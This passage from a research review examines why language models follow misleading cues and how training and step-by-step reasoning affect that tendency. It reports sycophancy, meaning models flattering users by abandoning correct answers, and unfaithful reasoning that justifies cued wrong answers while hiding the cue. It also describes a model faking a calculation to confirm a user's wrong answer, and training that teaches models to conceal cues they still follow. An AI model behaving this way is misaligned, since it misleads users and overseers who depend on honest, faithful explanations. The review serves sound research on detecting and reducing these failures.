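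With Qwen excluded, adding the cue raised the AUROC by 0.17 for suggested answers, but by only 0.04 for squares and 0.02 for wrong labels. The base models' activations therefore contained almost no trace of the few-shot cues beyond the content of the questions.

OLMo-2's developers also released checkpoints from between training stages. The flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's cue directions already had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with those of the final model. Gupta and colleagues concluded that tuning largely shapes susceptibility to cues.

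### In chat format, most base models can't answer

Three researchers from the July study revisited the question in October. *Many Biases, One Circuit*, by Gupta and colleagues, reports that four of six base models answered only 11% to 16% of the uncued questions correctly in chat format. A model can flip only on questions it answers correctly without the cue, so these four had few chances to flip.

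Low accuracy explains the small number of flips, but not the low flip *rate*, which is calculated only from questions answered correctly. The rate is probably low because base models often gave the same letter whatever the question, as four of them apparently did on the bets, and the July method counted answers that were correct by chance as resistance to the cue.

The October team therefore also tested the models on plain-text prompts that had no chat markers and ended with an answer marker. The table shows flip rates on questions that the base and tuned versions both answered correctly without the cue. It pools four cues, including wrong few-shot labels but not squares.

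| Model | Plain text: base | Plain text: tuned | Chat: base | Chat: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 70% | 62% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25% | 8% | 20% | 15% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

In chat format, tuning seems to make four of the six models flip far more. In plain text, five of the six flip less after tuning, and for four of them the drop is statistically significant. Qwen-2.5-7B, which looked like an exception in July, was the only one of the four July models in this table whose base version could answer reliably in chat format. That base version flipped more than the tuned version in both formats.

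OLMo is the exception, because its flip rate rises from 33% to 43% even in plain text. However, the increase is no longer significant when the written answers are scored instead of the letter probabilities. Some of OLMo's jump at supervised fine-tuning may therefore be a real rise in susceptibility, but much of it probably comes from the model learning to answer in chat format.

Much of the difference between the plain-text and chat results in *Many Biases, One Circuit* may come from the answer marker at the end of its plain-text prompts rather than from the chat markers. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), the assistant's reply in the chat prompts already began with "Answer:". Base models then answered with letters in chat format too, and suggestions influenced them about as much as in plain text.

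### A tuned model can flip less and still be influenced more

Flip rates also depend on how firmly a model holds its answer. Yao and colleagues measured a model's *lead*, the difference in log-probability between its own answer and the option the cue suggests. They call the amount by which the cue reduces this lead the *push*:

$$\text{push} = \text{lead without the cue} - \text{lead with the cue}.$$

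A cue can flip the answer to the cued option only if its push toward that option is at least as large as the original answer's lead. If the original answer leads by 2 in a base model and the cue's push is 3, the answer flips. If the lead is 8 in the tuned model and the push is 5, the answer stays the same, even though the cue had a stronger effect.

Across 13 checkpoints from five training lineages, tuning made the top answer's typical lead over the next best option two to twenty times as large. A larger lead makes an answer harder to flip, so the tuned models' lower flip rates in plain text don't show that tuning made them less susceptible. Tuning increased the push from a user's opinion in OLMo-2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral, but changed it little in the Llama models.

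A professor's claim already influenced every base model more than a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. But part of the professor's effect came from just mentioning a letter. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which makes no claim about the answer, had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. A wrong label in a demonstration also mentions a letter, so it may work partly in the same way, though Yao and colleagues did not test demonstrations.

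Tuning may also make models yield more to a user's objections. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while every tuned checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base model. But the form of the challenge matters. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), where the users' rebuttals became more elaborate, three base models gave up correct answers more often than the final models trained from them.

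### Do the heads exist before tuning?

Gupta and colleagues have less direct evidence that the heads already exist in base models than they have for tuned models, because they did not patch individual heads in unmodified base models. In one test, they reset one whole attention layer at a time to its uncued output. The most effective layer accounted for an average of 51% of flips in five base models and 54% in their tuned versions, and it was the same layer before and after tuning in three of the five. Chen and colleagues also found that Llama's base and tuned versions share opinion heads, which have a stronger effect after tuning.

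The researchers also tested whether tuning had stored cue-following in the heads' own weights. In Tülu-3, a fine-tuned version of Llama, they replaced the query and output weights of three readers and three writers with those from the base model. These weights determine what a head looks for and what it writes.

The tuned model chose the cued option on 80% of cued prompts before the replacement and on 81% to 82% afterwards, so the difference between the base and tuned models doesn't come from those weights. But the heads still received input from the tuned model's other layers, so tuning could have changed what reaches them.

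In the opposite direction, copying the tuned model's first twelve layers into the base model raised its share of cued answers in chat format from 21% to 90%. Its accuracy on uncued questions also rose, from 3% to 72%, so the copied layers supplied both the ability to answer in chat format and the susceptibility to cues.

### Two hundred ordinary examples are enough

If the base model already has the necessary heads, a little tuning in chat format should be enough for it to use them. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama's base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues. The tuned model chose the cued option on 86% to 94% of the test prompts, compared with 80% for the Tülu-3 version fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Training on 200 examples of code had almost the same effect (81% to 91%).

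To check whether these models used the same heads as Meta's own tuned Llama, the researchers reset eight heads they had found in that model. This reversed 54% to 73% of flips in the models trained on ordinary examples, while resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 3%. This result is good evidence that brief tuning makes the model use a mechanism mostly built during pretraining, since 200 examples without cues could hardly teach it to follow cues from scratch.

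The test prompts were ones on which Meta's tuned model flips its answer, and this selection tends to raise the percentages. The briefly trained models also answered only about half of the uncued questions correctly, compared with 73% for the fully fine-tuned model. But on prompts chosen without regard to any model's answers, the briefly trained models were on average as susceptible to cues as the fully fine-tuned one.

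Even without training, dialogue in the prompt has part of the same effect. Gupta and colleagues placed eight ordinary exchanges before each question, either as separate user and assistant turns or as question-and-answer pairs inside a single user message. They tested these prompts on 383 items:

| Model and prompt | Correct without cue | Susceptibility | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 48% | 0.31 | 77% |
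| Base, chat format | 3% | 0.06 | 0% |
| Base, chat, after eight dialogue turns | 25% | 0.14 | 46% |
| Base, chat, same text without roles | 14% | 0.04 | 0% |
| Fine-tuned, chat format | 56% | 0.47 | 63% |

The first and last rows show that the fine-tuned model flips less often than the base model in plain text but has higher susceptibility.

The dialogue raised susceptibility only when it was formatted as separate turns. Those turns also improved accuracy more than the same text without roles, which could explain the difference in susceptibility. To reduce this problem, the researchers compared the two versions on 41 items that the base model answered correctly with either one. The model flipped its answer on 19 of them after the dialogue turns and on none after the text without roles. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the effect was much weaker in Gemma-2-2B, which flipped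 on 7 of 42 items.

It remains unclear whether chat roles alone are enough. The researchers also tried turns in which a user states a wrong fact, but the base model then almost never gave the correct answer or the cued one.

### The last training stage makes cues stronger

Tülu-3 and OLMo-2 both end with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Gupta and colleagues compared each DPO checkpoint with the final model trained from it, in 13 tests across models of different sizes and several sets of cues. Susceptibility rose in 12 of the tests, and 11 of the increases remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Two of these tests used squares together with another cue, an irrelevant argument for a wrong option. The table shows the rise for individual cues:

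| Cue | Tülu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-13B | OLMo-2-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong few-shot | +0.132 | +0.060 | +0.010 | +0.013 |
| Squares | +0.073 | +0.026 | not tested | not tested |
| Suggested answer | +0.009 | +0.042 | +0.016 | +0.026 |

For wrong labels, the rise is clear in the two smaller models but indistinguishable from zero in the two larger ones. The scoring also uses the first letter of the answer, so part of the rise for the few-shot cues could be an artefact if reinforcement learning changed how often a model starts by answering the demonstration questions.

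The thirteenth test used the 70-billion-parameter Tülu-3 and found no change (−0.001). This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in large models, because that training stage changed the 70B model's weights only 1/45 as much as the 8B model's.

The rise probably extends beyond these tests. Yang and colleagues scored Tülu-3 and a newer OLMo-3 model on three benchmarks of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Five of the six scores rose between preference training and the final model, though three of the increases were below 2 points. But the result also depends on how the developer tunes the model. Meta's tuned Llama has the same base model as Tülu-3-8B, but its susceptibility is about 0.15 lower than the final Tülu-3-8B's.

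### Swapping attention between two checkpoints

To find out what the last stage changes inside the model, Gupta and colleagues used the swap described earlier, in which the DPO checkpoint and the final model each run with the other's attention weights in six middle layers. If $S$ is susceptibility, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{other}} - S_{\text{own}}}.$$

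For example, if the two checkpoints have susceptibilities of 0.20 and 0.30, and the swap raises the first to 0.27, then $M$ is 0.7. For suggested answers, $M$ was 0.72 and 0.73 in Tülu-3-8B and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo-2-7B. For squares, the swap could be assessed only in Tülu, because the two OLMo checkpoints did not differ measurably.

However, the swap failed a test that the researchers had set in advance, which required it to move more than twice as much of the difference as any control swap outside the middle and reader layers. In Tülu, random sets of layers that included layer 17, which contains the main writer head, moved 63% to 74% of the difference.

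For each model, the researchers then drew 20 new random sets that excluded the middle layers and any layers with readers or writers. None of these sets moved as much as 30%. This suggests that attention in the layers around the known heads carries much of the difference, but not that the six middle layers are special. The researchers noticed layer 17's role on these same questions, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

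They also *scaled* attention, multiplying a checkpoint's attention to the cue until its reader heads attended to the cued letter about as often as in the other checkpoint. In all, 13 of the rules they had set in advance were not met. Ten of these concern the training stages or the base models:

| Test | Rule set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in six middle layers | Moves over twice as much as the strongest control | Not met in Tülu |
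| First swap with squares and the other new cue | Controls move less than 30% | One Tülu control moved 47% |
| Scaling in all layers | Moves at least 60% in all four cases | 51% in one case |
| Scaling in the middle layers | Has at least 60% of the effect of scaling all layers | 54% in one OLMo case |
| Scaling in the reader heads only | Moves at least 60% | 36% to 37% in OLMo, nothing in Tülu |
| Scaling in base models | Susceptibility rises at every step | Dips at the last step in OLMo |
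| Swapping only the content that heads copy | Moves less than 30% | 33% to 38% in Tülu |
| Adding one fixed change to the queries | Moves at least 30% | 23% to 24% in OLMo |
| Readers' attention to the cued letter, original four cues | Rises clearly in the last stage | No clear rise in Tülu |
| Three most strongly worded cues | Flip rates differ between stages | Two already near 100%, no clear difference for the third |

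Several of these are near misses, but the reader-head result is more serious. In Tülu, changing how much those heads attend to the cue did not move susceptibility towards the other checkpoint's level at all, so their attention alone can't explain the difference between the stages. The evidence that susceptibility rises is stronger than the evidence for how it rises, although the researchers set decision rules in advance for only four of the 13 stage tests.

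### Pretraining supplies the ability, tuning decides where it shows

The plain-text results contradict the July study's claim that pretrained models rarely follow cues. The study's data still support a narrower claim, that tuning determines *which* questions a model flips on and how its activations separate those questions from the rest. The test on base activations addressed this claim directly, because it used the tuned models' flips.

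A different task provides similar evidence. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested how far 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages gave in to users about moral judgements. In most lineages, the models already gave in before post-training, and later stages sometimes raised the average and sometimes lowered it.

But a base model's behaviour predicted little about *which* judgements its tuned version would abandon under pressure. For Tülu-3-8B, predicting these from the DPO checkpoint's behaviour removed 85% of the error that remained after accounting for the model's answers without pressure. Predicting them from another tuned model with the same base removed only 19%.

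Pretraining and tuning are also not cleanly separated. In OLMo-3-7B, the tendency to give in rose sharply when the developers added instruction data late in pretraining. Qwen-2.5's developers used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining data and generate part of it. A current "base model" may therefore already have learned some of an assistant's habits.

The best evidence that pretraining is enough to make models follow few-shot cues comes from older models that were never tuned as assistants. GPT-J copied false labels, and OPT followed meaningless triggers. McKenzie and colleagues found similar evidence for hindsight information, as Anthropic's models increasingly judged bets by their results as pretraining went on.

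Nobody has separately measured how often current base models follow squares or bet results in plain text, or whether 200 ordinary examples make them do so in chat format. None of the stage comparisons or attention swaps included bets. Rerunning the July prompts in plain text would be an easy first step, as long as the experimenter checks that each base model's answers vary with the question.

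## Does step-by-step reasoning correct the cue or justify it?

Step-by-step reasoning often overrides the cue when the model can work out the answer from the question itself. But when the answer depends on recalled facts or judgement, the reasoning often justifies the cued option, usually without mentioning the cue. Almost all the evidence on heads and directions comes from immediate one-letter answers, so it is little help in predicting which will happen.

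### Arithmetic and knowledge questions

*Many Biases, One Circuit* offers the clearest comparison. Gupta and colleagues tested two checkpoints of Tülu-3-8B on arithmetic problems and knowledge questions with the suggested-answer cue. Each checkpoint answered either immediately or after reasoning step by step. They counted only questions that the checkpoint answered correctly both ways without the cue. The table shows how often it switched to the cued answer when the cue was present.

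| Checkpoint | Arithmetic: immediate | Arithmetic: reasoned | Knowledge: immediate | Knowledge: reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 79% | 19% | 88% | 63% |
| Final | 90% | 1% | 96% | 65% |
| Both together | 84% | 10% | 92% | 64% |

Reasoning prevented most flips on arithmetic questions but fewer than a third of those on knowledge questions. If a user suggests that 17 × 6 is 112, the model can write 60 + 42 = 102 without using the suggestion. On a knowledge question, the model reasons mostly from statements it recalls, and it can recall or stress the ones that favour the cued option. The result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

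The last training stage widened the gap. Immediate answers then flipped more often on both kinds of question, while flips almost disappeared when the model reasoned through arithmetic questions before answering. This stage rewards answers that a program can check, so it may have made the model's calculations more reliable. The percentages are slightly uncertain because the program that extracted the final answers misread some responses.

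Nobody seems to have run the same comparison with squares or wrongly labelled demonstrations.

### Recalculating the bets

The bets resemble arithmetic, because the prompt contains every number needed for the expected value. In their PaLM test with an extra solved prompt, Wei and colleagues also tried adding written reasoning to that prompt's answer. The models then reasoned in the same way:

| PaLM model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
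|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| 8 billion | 14.0% | 56.5% |
| 62 billion | 61.3% | 90.8% |
| 540 billion | 86.7% | 97.1% |

Without reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model followed the result in six of every seven bets. With reasoning, it scored only slightly better than guessing, so it had probably stopped relying on the result but still couldn't judge the odds well. The two larger models could apparently set the result aside and judge the odds well.

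But the written example may have helped in two ways. It got the models to calculate, and it presumably also showed them that the criterion was expected value, which the original ten bets don't make clear.

Reasoning without such an example may help much less. In Chua and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step before answering and still got 48% of the misleading bets wrong. GPT-3.5 and PaLM are different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the result shows that a model can be given all the numbers and still reason from the wrong rule.

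Reasoning didn't help every model with arithmetic either. In Repetitive Algebra, where the last solved equation suggests a wrong answer, it raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's accuracy from 16.9% to 46.0% but lowered the largest model's from 79.3% to 64.5%. Some of that drop may come from the scoring. Wei and colleagues scored answers given without reasoning by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, but required answers written after reasoning to match the correct answer exactly.

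### Arguments for the cued answer

A model's reasoning rarely reveals that a cue led to its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used few-shot prompts in which the correct option was always (A). According to Chua and colleagues, the models then wrote reasoning that justified (A) on a new question, without mentioning the pattern. Chua and colleagues later found that GPT-3.5 rarely followed this pattern, but they used different questions, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

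In one example of such a justification for the wrong few-shot cue, GPT-3.5 was asked what is most likely to produce stronger economic growth. The right answer was (D), investment tax credits, but the cue pointed to (C), a falling stock of capital goods. An economy with fewer machines and buildings would normally produce less. But GPT-3.5 wrote that a falling stock "can indicate that businesses are investing in new and more efficient technologies", and chose (C).

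A reader who doesn't know the subject might accept this argument. The error is easier to catch in another response, where GPT-3.5 wrote that a falling capital stock was unlikely to produce growth and that tax credits could, but still chose (C).

Chua and colleagues call reasoning *coherent* if it is consistent and supports the final answer, even if its premises are false. They found that 27.2% of GPT-3.5's reasoned responses on MMLU were coherent arguments for the wrong option the cue suggested. They chose MMLU partly because they couldn't judge the correct answers themselves, which put them in the position of an ordinary user checking a model's work.

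They also read 1,040 responses that agreed with a cue, taken from GPT-3.5 and two further-trained versions of it. The responses sometimes mentioned a user's suggestion or an argument for a wrong option, but in at most 14% of cases for any version. No response mentioned the squares, the wrong label or the hindsight cue.

This check is weaker for hindsight than the total number of responses would imply. If Chua and colleagues spread the responses evenly over cues and question collections, only about 35 concerned bets. Even with no mentions in those 35, the true rate could be as high as about 8%. What counts as a mention is also less clear for bets, because the result is part of the story. A model could give David's win as its reason without saying that the earlier examples had suggested judging bets by their results.

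Gupta and colleagues found the same omission in newer models. In 109 reasoned answers, Tülu-3 and OLMo-2 checkpoints followed a suggestion on a knowledge question. A keyword search flagged two of these answers as possibly mentioning the suggestion, but neither did. However, a keyword search can miss unusual wording, and nine of the stored responses were incomplete.

### How often reasoning models mention few-shot cues

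*Reasoning models*, which developers train mostly by reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before they answer, mention cues more often than other models do. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises a test from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. These averages pool six kinds of hint, so they don't give a rate for few-shot cues.

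Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured those cues separately on MMLU questions. They asked every model, including the non-reasoning models, to reason step by step. A second model then judged whether the reasoning described the cue's influence on the answer, and merely repeating the cue didn't count. In the table, "switched" is how often the model changed its answer to the cued option, and "mentioned" is the share of those switches in which the reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence. The first three rows are reasoning models.

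| Model | Squares: switched | Squares: mentioned | Wrong few-shot: switched | Wrong few-shot: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 22% | 35% | 22% | 49% |
| QwQ-32B | 16% | 17% | 15% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20% | 1% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15% | 1% | 20% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 14% | 1% | 7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 3% | 14% | 0% |
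| GPT-4o | 15% | 1% | 12% | 1% |

The reasoning models mentioned the cues far more often but were not consistently harder to mislead. DeepSeek-R1 switched to the cued answer less often than DeepSeek-V3, while the Gemini and Qwen reasoning models switched slightly more often than their non-reasoning counterparts. Even R1 switched to the option marked with a square without mentioning the square on almost 10% of the questions.

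The switching rates given at the start covered only GPT-3.5 and small open models, and these results extend them to larger systems. Adding a neutral phrase to the prompt changed 1% to 4% of answers, so the cue caused most of these switches. These rates aren't flip rates, though, because they include questions the model had initially answered wrongly.

In some acknowledgements, the model finds one answer and chooses another. The Gemini reasoning model calculated that (A) was correct, then wrote "I need to select the option marked with the black square". It took the demonstrations to mean that the user wanted the marked option. Better reasoning about the question wouldn't help in such a case, because the model has misunderstood what the user wants.

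When a model acknowledges the cue, that doesn't prove the cue changed its answer either. With the squares, 68% to 88% of the reasoning models' acknowledgements came from answers that had switched. With wrong labels, the figure was 84% for Gemini but 49% for QwQ and 37% for R1. These models sometimes cited the wrong label as the reason for an answer they would have given anyway.

Models seem to acknowledge a cue more often when it points openly to an answer. When Chua and Evans told the same three reasoning models that a Stanford professor favoured an option, the models acknowledged the professor's influence in 47% to 68% of switches. Young tested written hints on 12 open reasoning models and found acknowledgement rates from 40% to 90%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 75%, almost twice the earlier 39%. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

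Young's study included no few-shot cues, so its high rates don't apply to squares. But it does show that models mention a hint far more often in their reasoning than in their final replies. By keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces referred to the hint, compared with only 28.6% of their final replies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B referred to it in 93% of traces and never in a reply.

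Chua and Evans suggest that ordinary assistants learned to leave cues out of their responses. Developers often train them with a *reward model*, which scores whole responses by how much people would like them, whereas DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on whether its final answers were correct. To test this, Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to rate pairs of responses that gave the same answer, only one of which acknowledged the cue. For the squares, GPT-4o rated the response that didn't mention the cue higher in 86% of the comparisons for Gemini and 95% for QwQ. This is indirect evidence, because GPT-4o was a stand-in for developers' reward models.

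### Working backwards from a hint

A model can also start from the suggested answer and look for steps that lead to it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced such a case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A user asked for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down to a whole number, and said they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and confirmed the user's answer.

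The tracing showed that the model got the 0.8 from the user's answer by working out which value, multiplied by 5, would give 4. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

This was an arithmetic problem, but Haiku couldn't calculate that cosine without a tool. When the problem contained the square root of 0.64 instead, Haiku calculated it. Reasoning therefore protects an answer only if the model can do the calculation. That may be why, with reasoning, the two larger PaLM models judged most bets correctly while the two smaller ones scored close to guessing.

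Nobody has published such a trace for a few-shot cue, but one of Chua and Evans's examples looks outwardly similar. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning favoured (B) before it mentioned the square beside (D). The model then treated the square as the user's sign that (D) was correct and wrote "I need to figure out why".

The only internal evidence on the benchmark cues comes from a pilot test by Gupta and colleagues. When the model reasoned first, the cue directions were weaker and pointed a different way. They give no figures and don't say which cues they tested.

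Timing may explain the difference. A model that answers immediately is about to write a letter, but one that reasons first is about to write the first word of an explanation. At that point, it may not yet have formed a preference for the cued letter, or may represent that preference differently.

To test whether the written reasoning carries the cue's effect, an experimenter could take the reasoning from a prompt with squares, cut off the final answer, place the text after the same prompt without squares, and let the model write only the answer letter. If the model still chose the cued option, the reasoning alone would be enough to produce the effect. If it chose the correct answer, the model must have been relying on the squares themselves when it originally answered.

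### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

More reasoning can also draw a model towards irrelevant information. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* reports tests that added irrelevant mathematical statements to trivial questions, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer.

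When the prompt contained five such statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest. This happened only when the researchers let the length of R1's reasoning vary, not when they set it. The long responses may therefore have been a sign of confusion rather than its cause.

In another test, closer to a real prediction problem, the models predicted the grades of 500 students from details such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time was the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation to actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer without examples in the prompt, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its errors increased.

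Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse with longer reasoning, but Qwen3-32B improved, and several models showed no clear trend. When the models set their own reasoning length, most of these trends disappeared.

Few-shot examples largely corrected the problem. With 8 or 16 other students and their grades in the prompt, every model made smaller errors, and Opus 4 continued to rely on study time however long it reasoned. In their reasoning, the models looked for the most similar students and based their predictions on those students' grades. This worked because the examples were real students with correct grades, whereas in the wrong few-shot cue, the most similar example has the wrong label.

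## What does training against cues change inside the model?

Training against cues mostly makes a model give them less weight. In the two small models that researchers have examined most closely, the attention heads that carry cues still carry them after training, and correct cues lose about as much influence as wrong ones. That evidence comes from training against suggested answers. The only result for the bets comes from GPT-3.5's answers.

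### Four ways to match two prompts

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a cued prompt as it does to the same prompt without the cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain it with the question "What is 2+2?", which the model answers with "4". The experimenter then adds "A math expert usually answers 5" to the prompt and trains the model to still answer "4". The training target is the model's own answer to the uncued prompt, so nobody has to supply the correct answer.

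The four main methods match different things between the cued and uncued prompts. *Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), from Chua and colleagues' benchmark paper, matches the words of the reply. It minimises $-\log P(y \mid \text{cued prompt})$, where $y$ is the model's reply to the uncued prompt.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan et al., 2025) introduced *activation consistency training* (ACT). ACT penalises the squared distance between the residual stream activations for the cued and uncued prompts, at the tokens they share after the cue. Unlike activation patching, it changes the weights, so the model learns to produce the uncued activations itself.

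*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces *attention consistency training* (AttCT). This method penalises differences in how each head distributes its attention over the text shared by the prompts with and without the cue.

*Rate-matching consistency training* (RMCT) uses reinforcement learning to match how often the model gives the cued answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, sample many answers to both prompts and reward each cued-prompt answer by

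$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p),$$

where $p$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the rates of the cued answer with and without the cue, and $T$ is 1 if this answer is the cued one and 0 otherwise. If the rates are 40% and 5%, the cued answer earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21 and any other answer earns −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. Once the rates are equal, the reward is zero.

RMCT doesn't constrain the rest of the reply, which matters when the model reasons before answering. BCT's target reply never mentions the cue, because the model wrote it without seeing one. A model can therefore get closer to the target by not mentioning a cue that it still follows. Imran and colleagues found that after BCT, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the cue less often in responses that switched to the cued answer, including for cues absent from training. RMCT didn't clearly reduce mentions of any untrained cue, and it increased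 mentions of the squares in GPT-OSS.

### Partial transfer in GPT-3.5

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 against suggested answers and then tested it on other cues. As a control, they trained it on its own answers to uncued prompts. The table gives biased reasoning rates in percentage points:

| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
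| Wrong few-shot | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Squares | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Hindsight | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |

The rate fell by 31 points for squares and 9 for the hindsight bets, but it also fell by 18 points for squares in the control, which was trained without cues. Relative to the control, BCT lowered the rate by 64% for the wrong few-shot cue, 38% for squares and 24% for hindsight.

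We would expect some transfer if different cues share their last step, but also if the model had learned to rely more on its own answer, whatever else the prompt contained. Chua and colleagues found the transfer to few-shot patterns interesting because picking up a false pattern plausibly involves a different mechanism from trusting a claim about the answer.

The amount of transfer between two cues also depends on how varied the wording of the training data is, so it doesn't measure how much mechanism the cues share. BCT reduced the rate for untrained cues by 37% on average when the training data had many paraphrases of the suggestion, and by 20% when it had a single wording, with the same model and test cues. The weak transfer to bets may therefore mean that the training examples were too unlike bets, not that bets use separate heads.

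When Chua and colleagues used BCT to train GPT-3.5 only on replies without reasoning, the rate at which it followed untrained cues still fell by 30% when it reasoned before answering. The training must have changed something that affects both immediate and reasoned answers, though nobody looked inside the model to see what it was.

### The four methods on the same data

In their October study of consistency training, Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with all four methods on 1,213 questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. The table gives each model's flip rates as a share of the questions it could answer without the cue.

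| Training | Gemma: suggested | Gemma: wrong few-shot | Gemma: squares | Llama: suggested | Llama: wrong few-shot | Llama: squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 50% | 44% | 56% | 43% | 28% |
| BCT | 12% | 51% | 29% | 35% | 36% | 37% |
| ACT | 24% | 54% | 44% | 24% | 37% | 20% |
| AttCT | 26% | 49% | 43% | 27% | 39% | 24% |
| RMCT | 9% | 33% | 20% | 4% | 25% | 21% |

Every method worked against suggested answers, but only RMCT clearly reduced errors from the wrong few-shot cue. For the squares cue, BCT and RMCT clearly reduced errors in Gemma, and ACT did so in Llama. The Llama figures for squares also depend on how one scores replies that list answers to the demonstrations. BCT made both models *more* likely to follow an argument for a wrong option.

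Part of RMCT's apparent success in Gemma is an artefact of the trained model's preference for answering D. The model chose D on 54% of uncued questions, and a model that favours D will seem to resist any cue that names another letter. When Gupta and colleagues corrected for this preference, RMCT was no better than BCT on untrained cues in Gemma, but it was still clearly better in Llama.

BCT transferred much better to wrong labels in GPT-3.5 than in either of these models. The GPT-3.5 training used about eight times as many examples, varied the position of the suggestion and included reasoning, so the difference may come from the training rather than the models. The October study did not test bets.

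### Correct suggestions lose their influence too

To test whether training preserves the benefit of correct user suggestions, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answered wrongly both before and after training, and added a suggestion of either the correct answer or another wrong option. BCT cut the share of correct suggestions that Gemma followed from 62% to 6%, and the share of wrong ones from 57% to 5%. ACT cut Llama's shares from 66% to 18% for correct suggestions and from 57% to 15% for wrong ones. Across all methods and both models, the two drops differed by at most 7 percentage points.

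This follows from the objectives, since a model satisfies each one best by ignoring the cue. BCT can also teach a model to reject correct suggestions. The training set had 239 questions with a correct suggestion, and for 144 of them the target, which was Gemma's own answer without the cue, disagreed with the suggestion.

However, the models had little selectivity to lose on these questions, since before training they followed correct suggestions only slightly more often than wrong ones, presumably because they didn't know the answers. The harm from ignoring a cue also depends on the cue. A user may know something the model doesn't, but a square is a poor reason to choose an answer even when it marks the right one. The test with correct cues covered only suggestions.

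### Suggestions after the options still work

The training also protects the models much less when the suggestion comes after the answer options. Each cell shows the share of cue-following that training removed, first for Gemma and then for Llama. A negative number means the model followed the suggestion more often than before training.

| Training | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
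|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 95% / 72% | 89% / 46% | 40% / −15% | 18% / −21% |
| ACT | 92% / 93% | 79% / 70% | 13% / 10% | 9% / 7% |
| AttCT | 91% / 92% | 78% / 67% | 6% / 7% | 3% / 5% |
| RMCT | 92% / 97% | 92% / 92% | 54% / 75% | 38% / 62% |

Gemma's preference for D inflates its RMCT figures measured after the options. Under a stricter count, Gemma's figures fall to 18% and 10%, while Llama's remain above 50%, so RMCT in Llama is a real exception.

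Suggestions placed after the answer options influence the untrained models more than those placed before, but that doesn't explain why ACT reduces their influence less. Among suggestions of similar initial strength, ACT in Llama removed 82% of cue-following when the suggestion came before the options and 17% when it came after.

One possible reason is that only text before the options can change how the model represents them, as in Sun and colleagues' persuasion experiments. Training with early suggestions may protect the model only against this effect. But position can't explain the weak transfer to wrong labels in the demonstrations, because these also come before the final options. The models may have learned to discount a user's claims but not the labels in examples.

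Varying the suggestion's position during BCT can reduce the dependence on position. When Gupta and colleagues did this, training removed 93% of cue-following in Gemma and 55% in Llama for suggestions at the end of the prompt. But in Llama, the reduction in cue-following for suggestions before the question fell from 72% to 38%.

### The same heads carry the remaining errors

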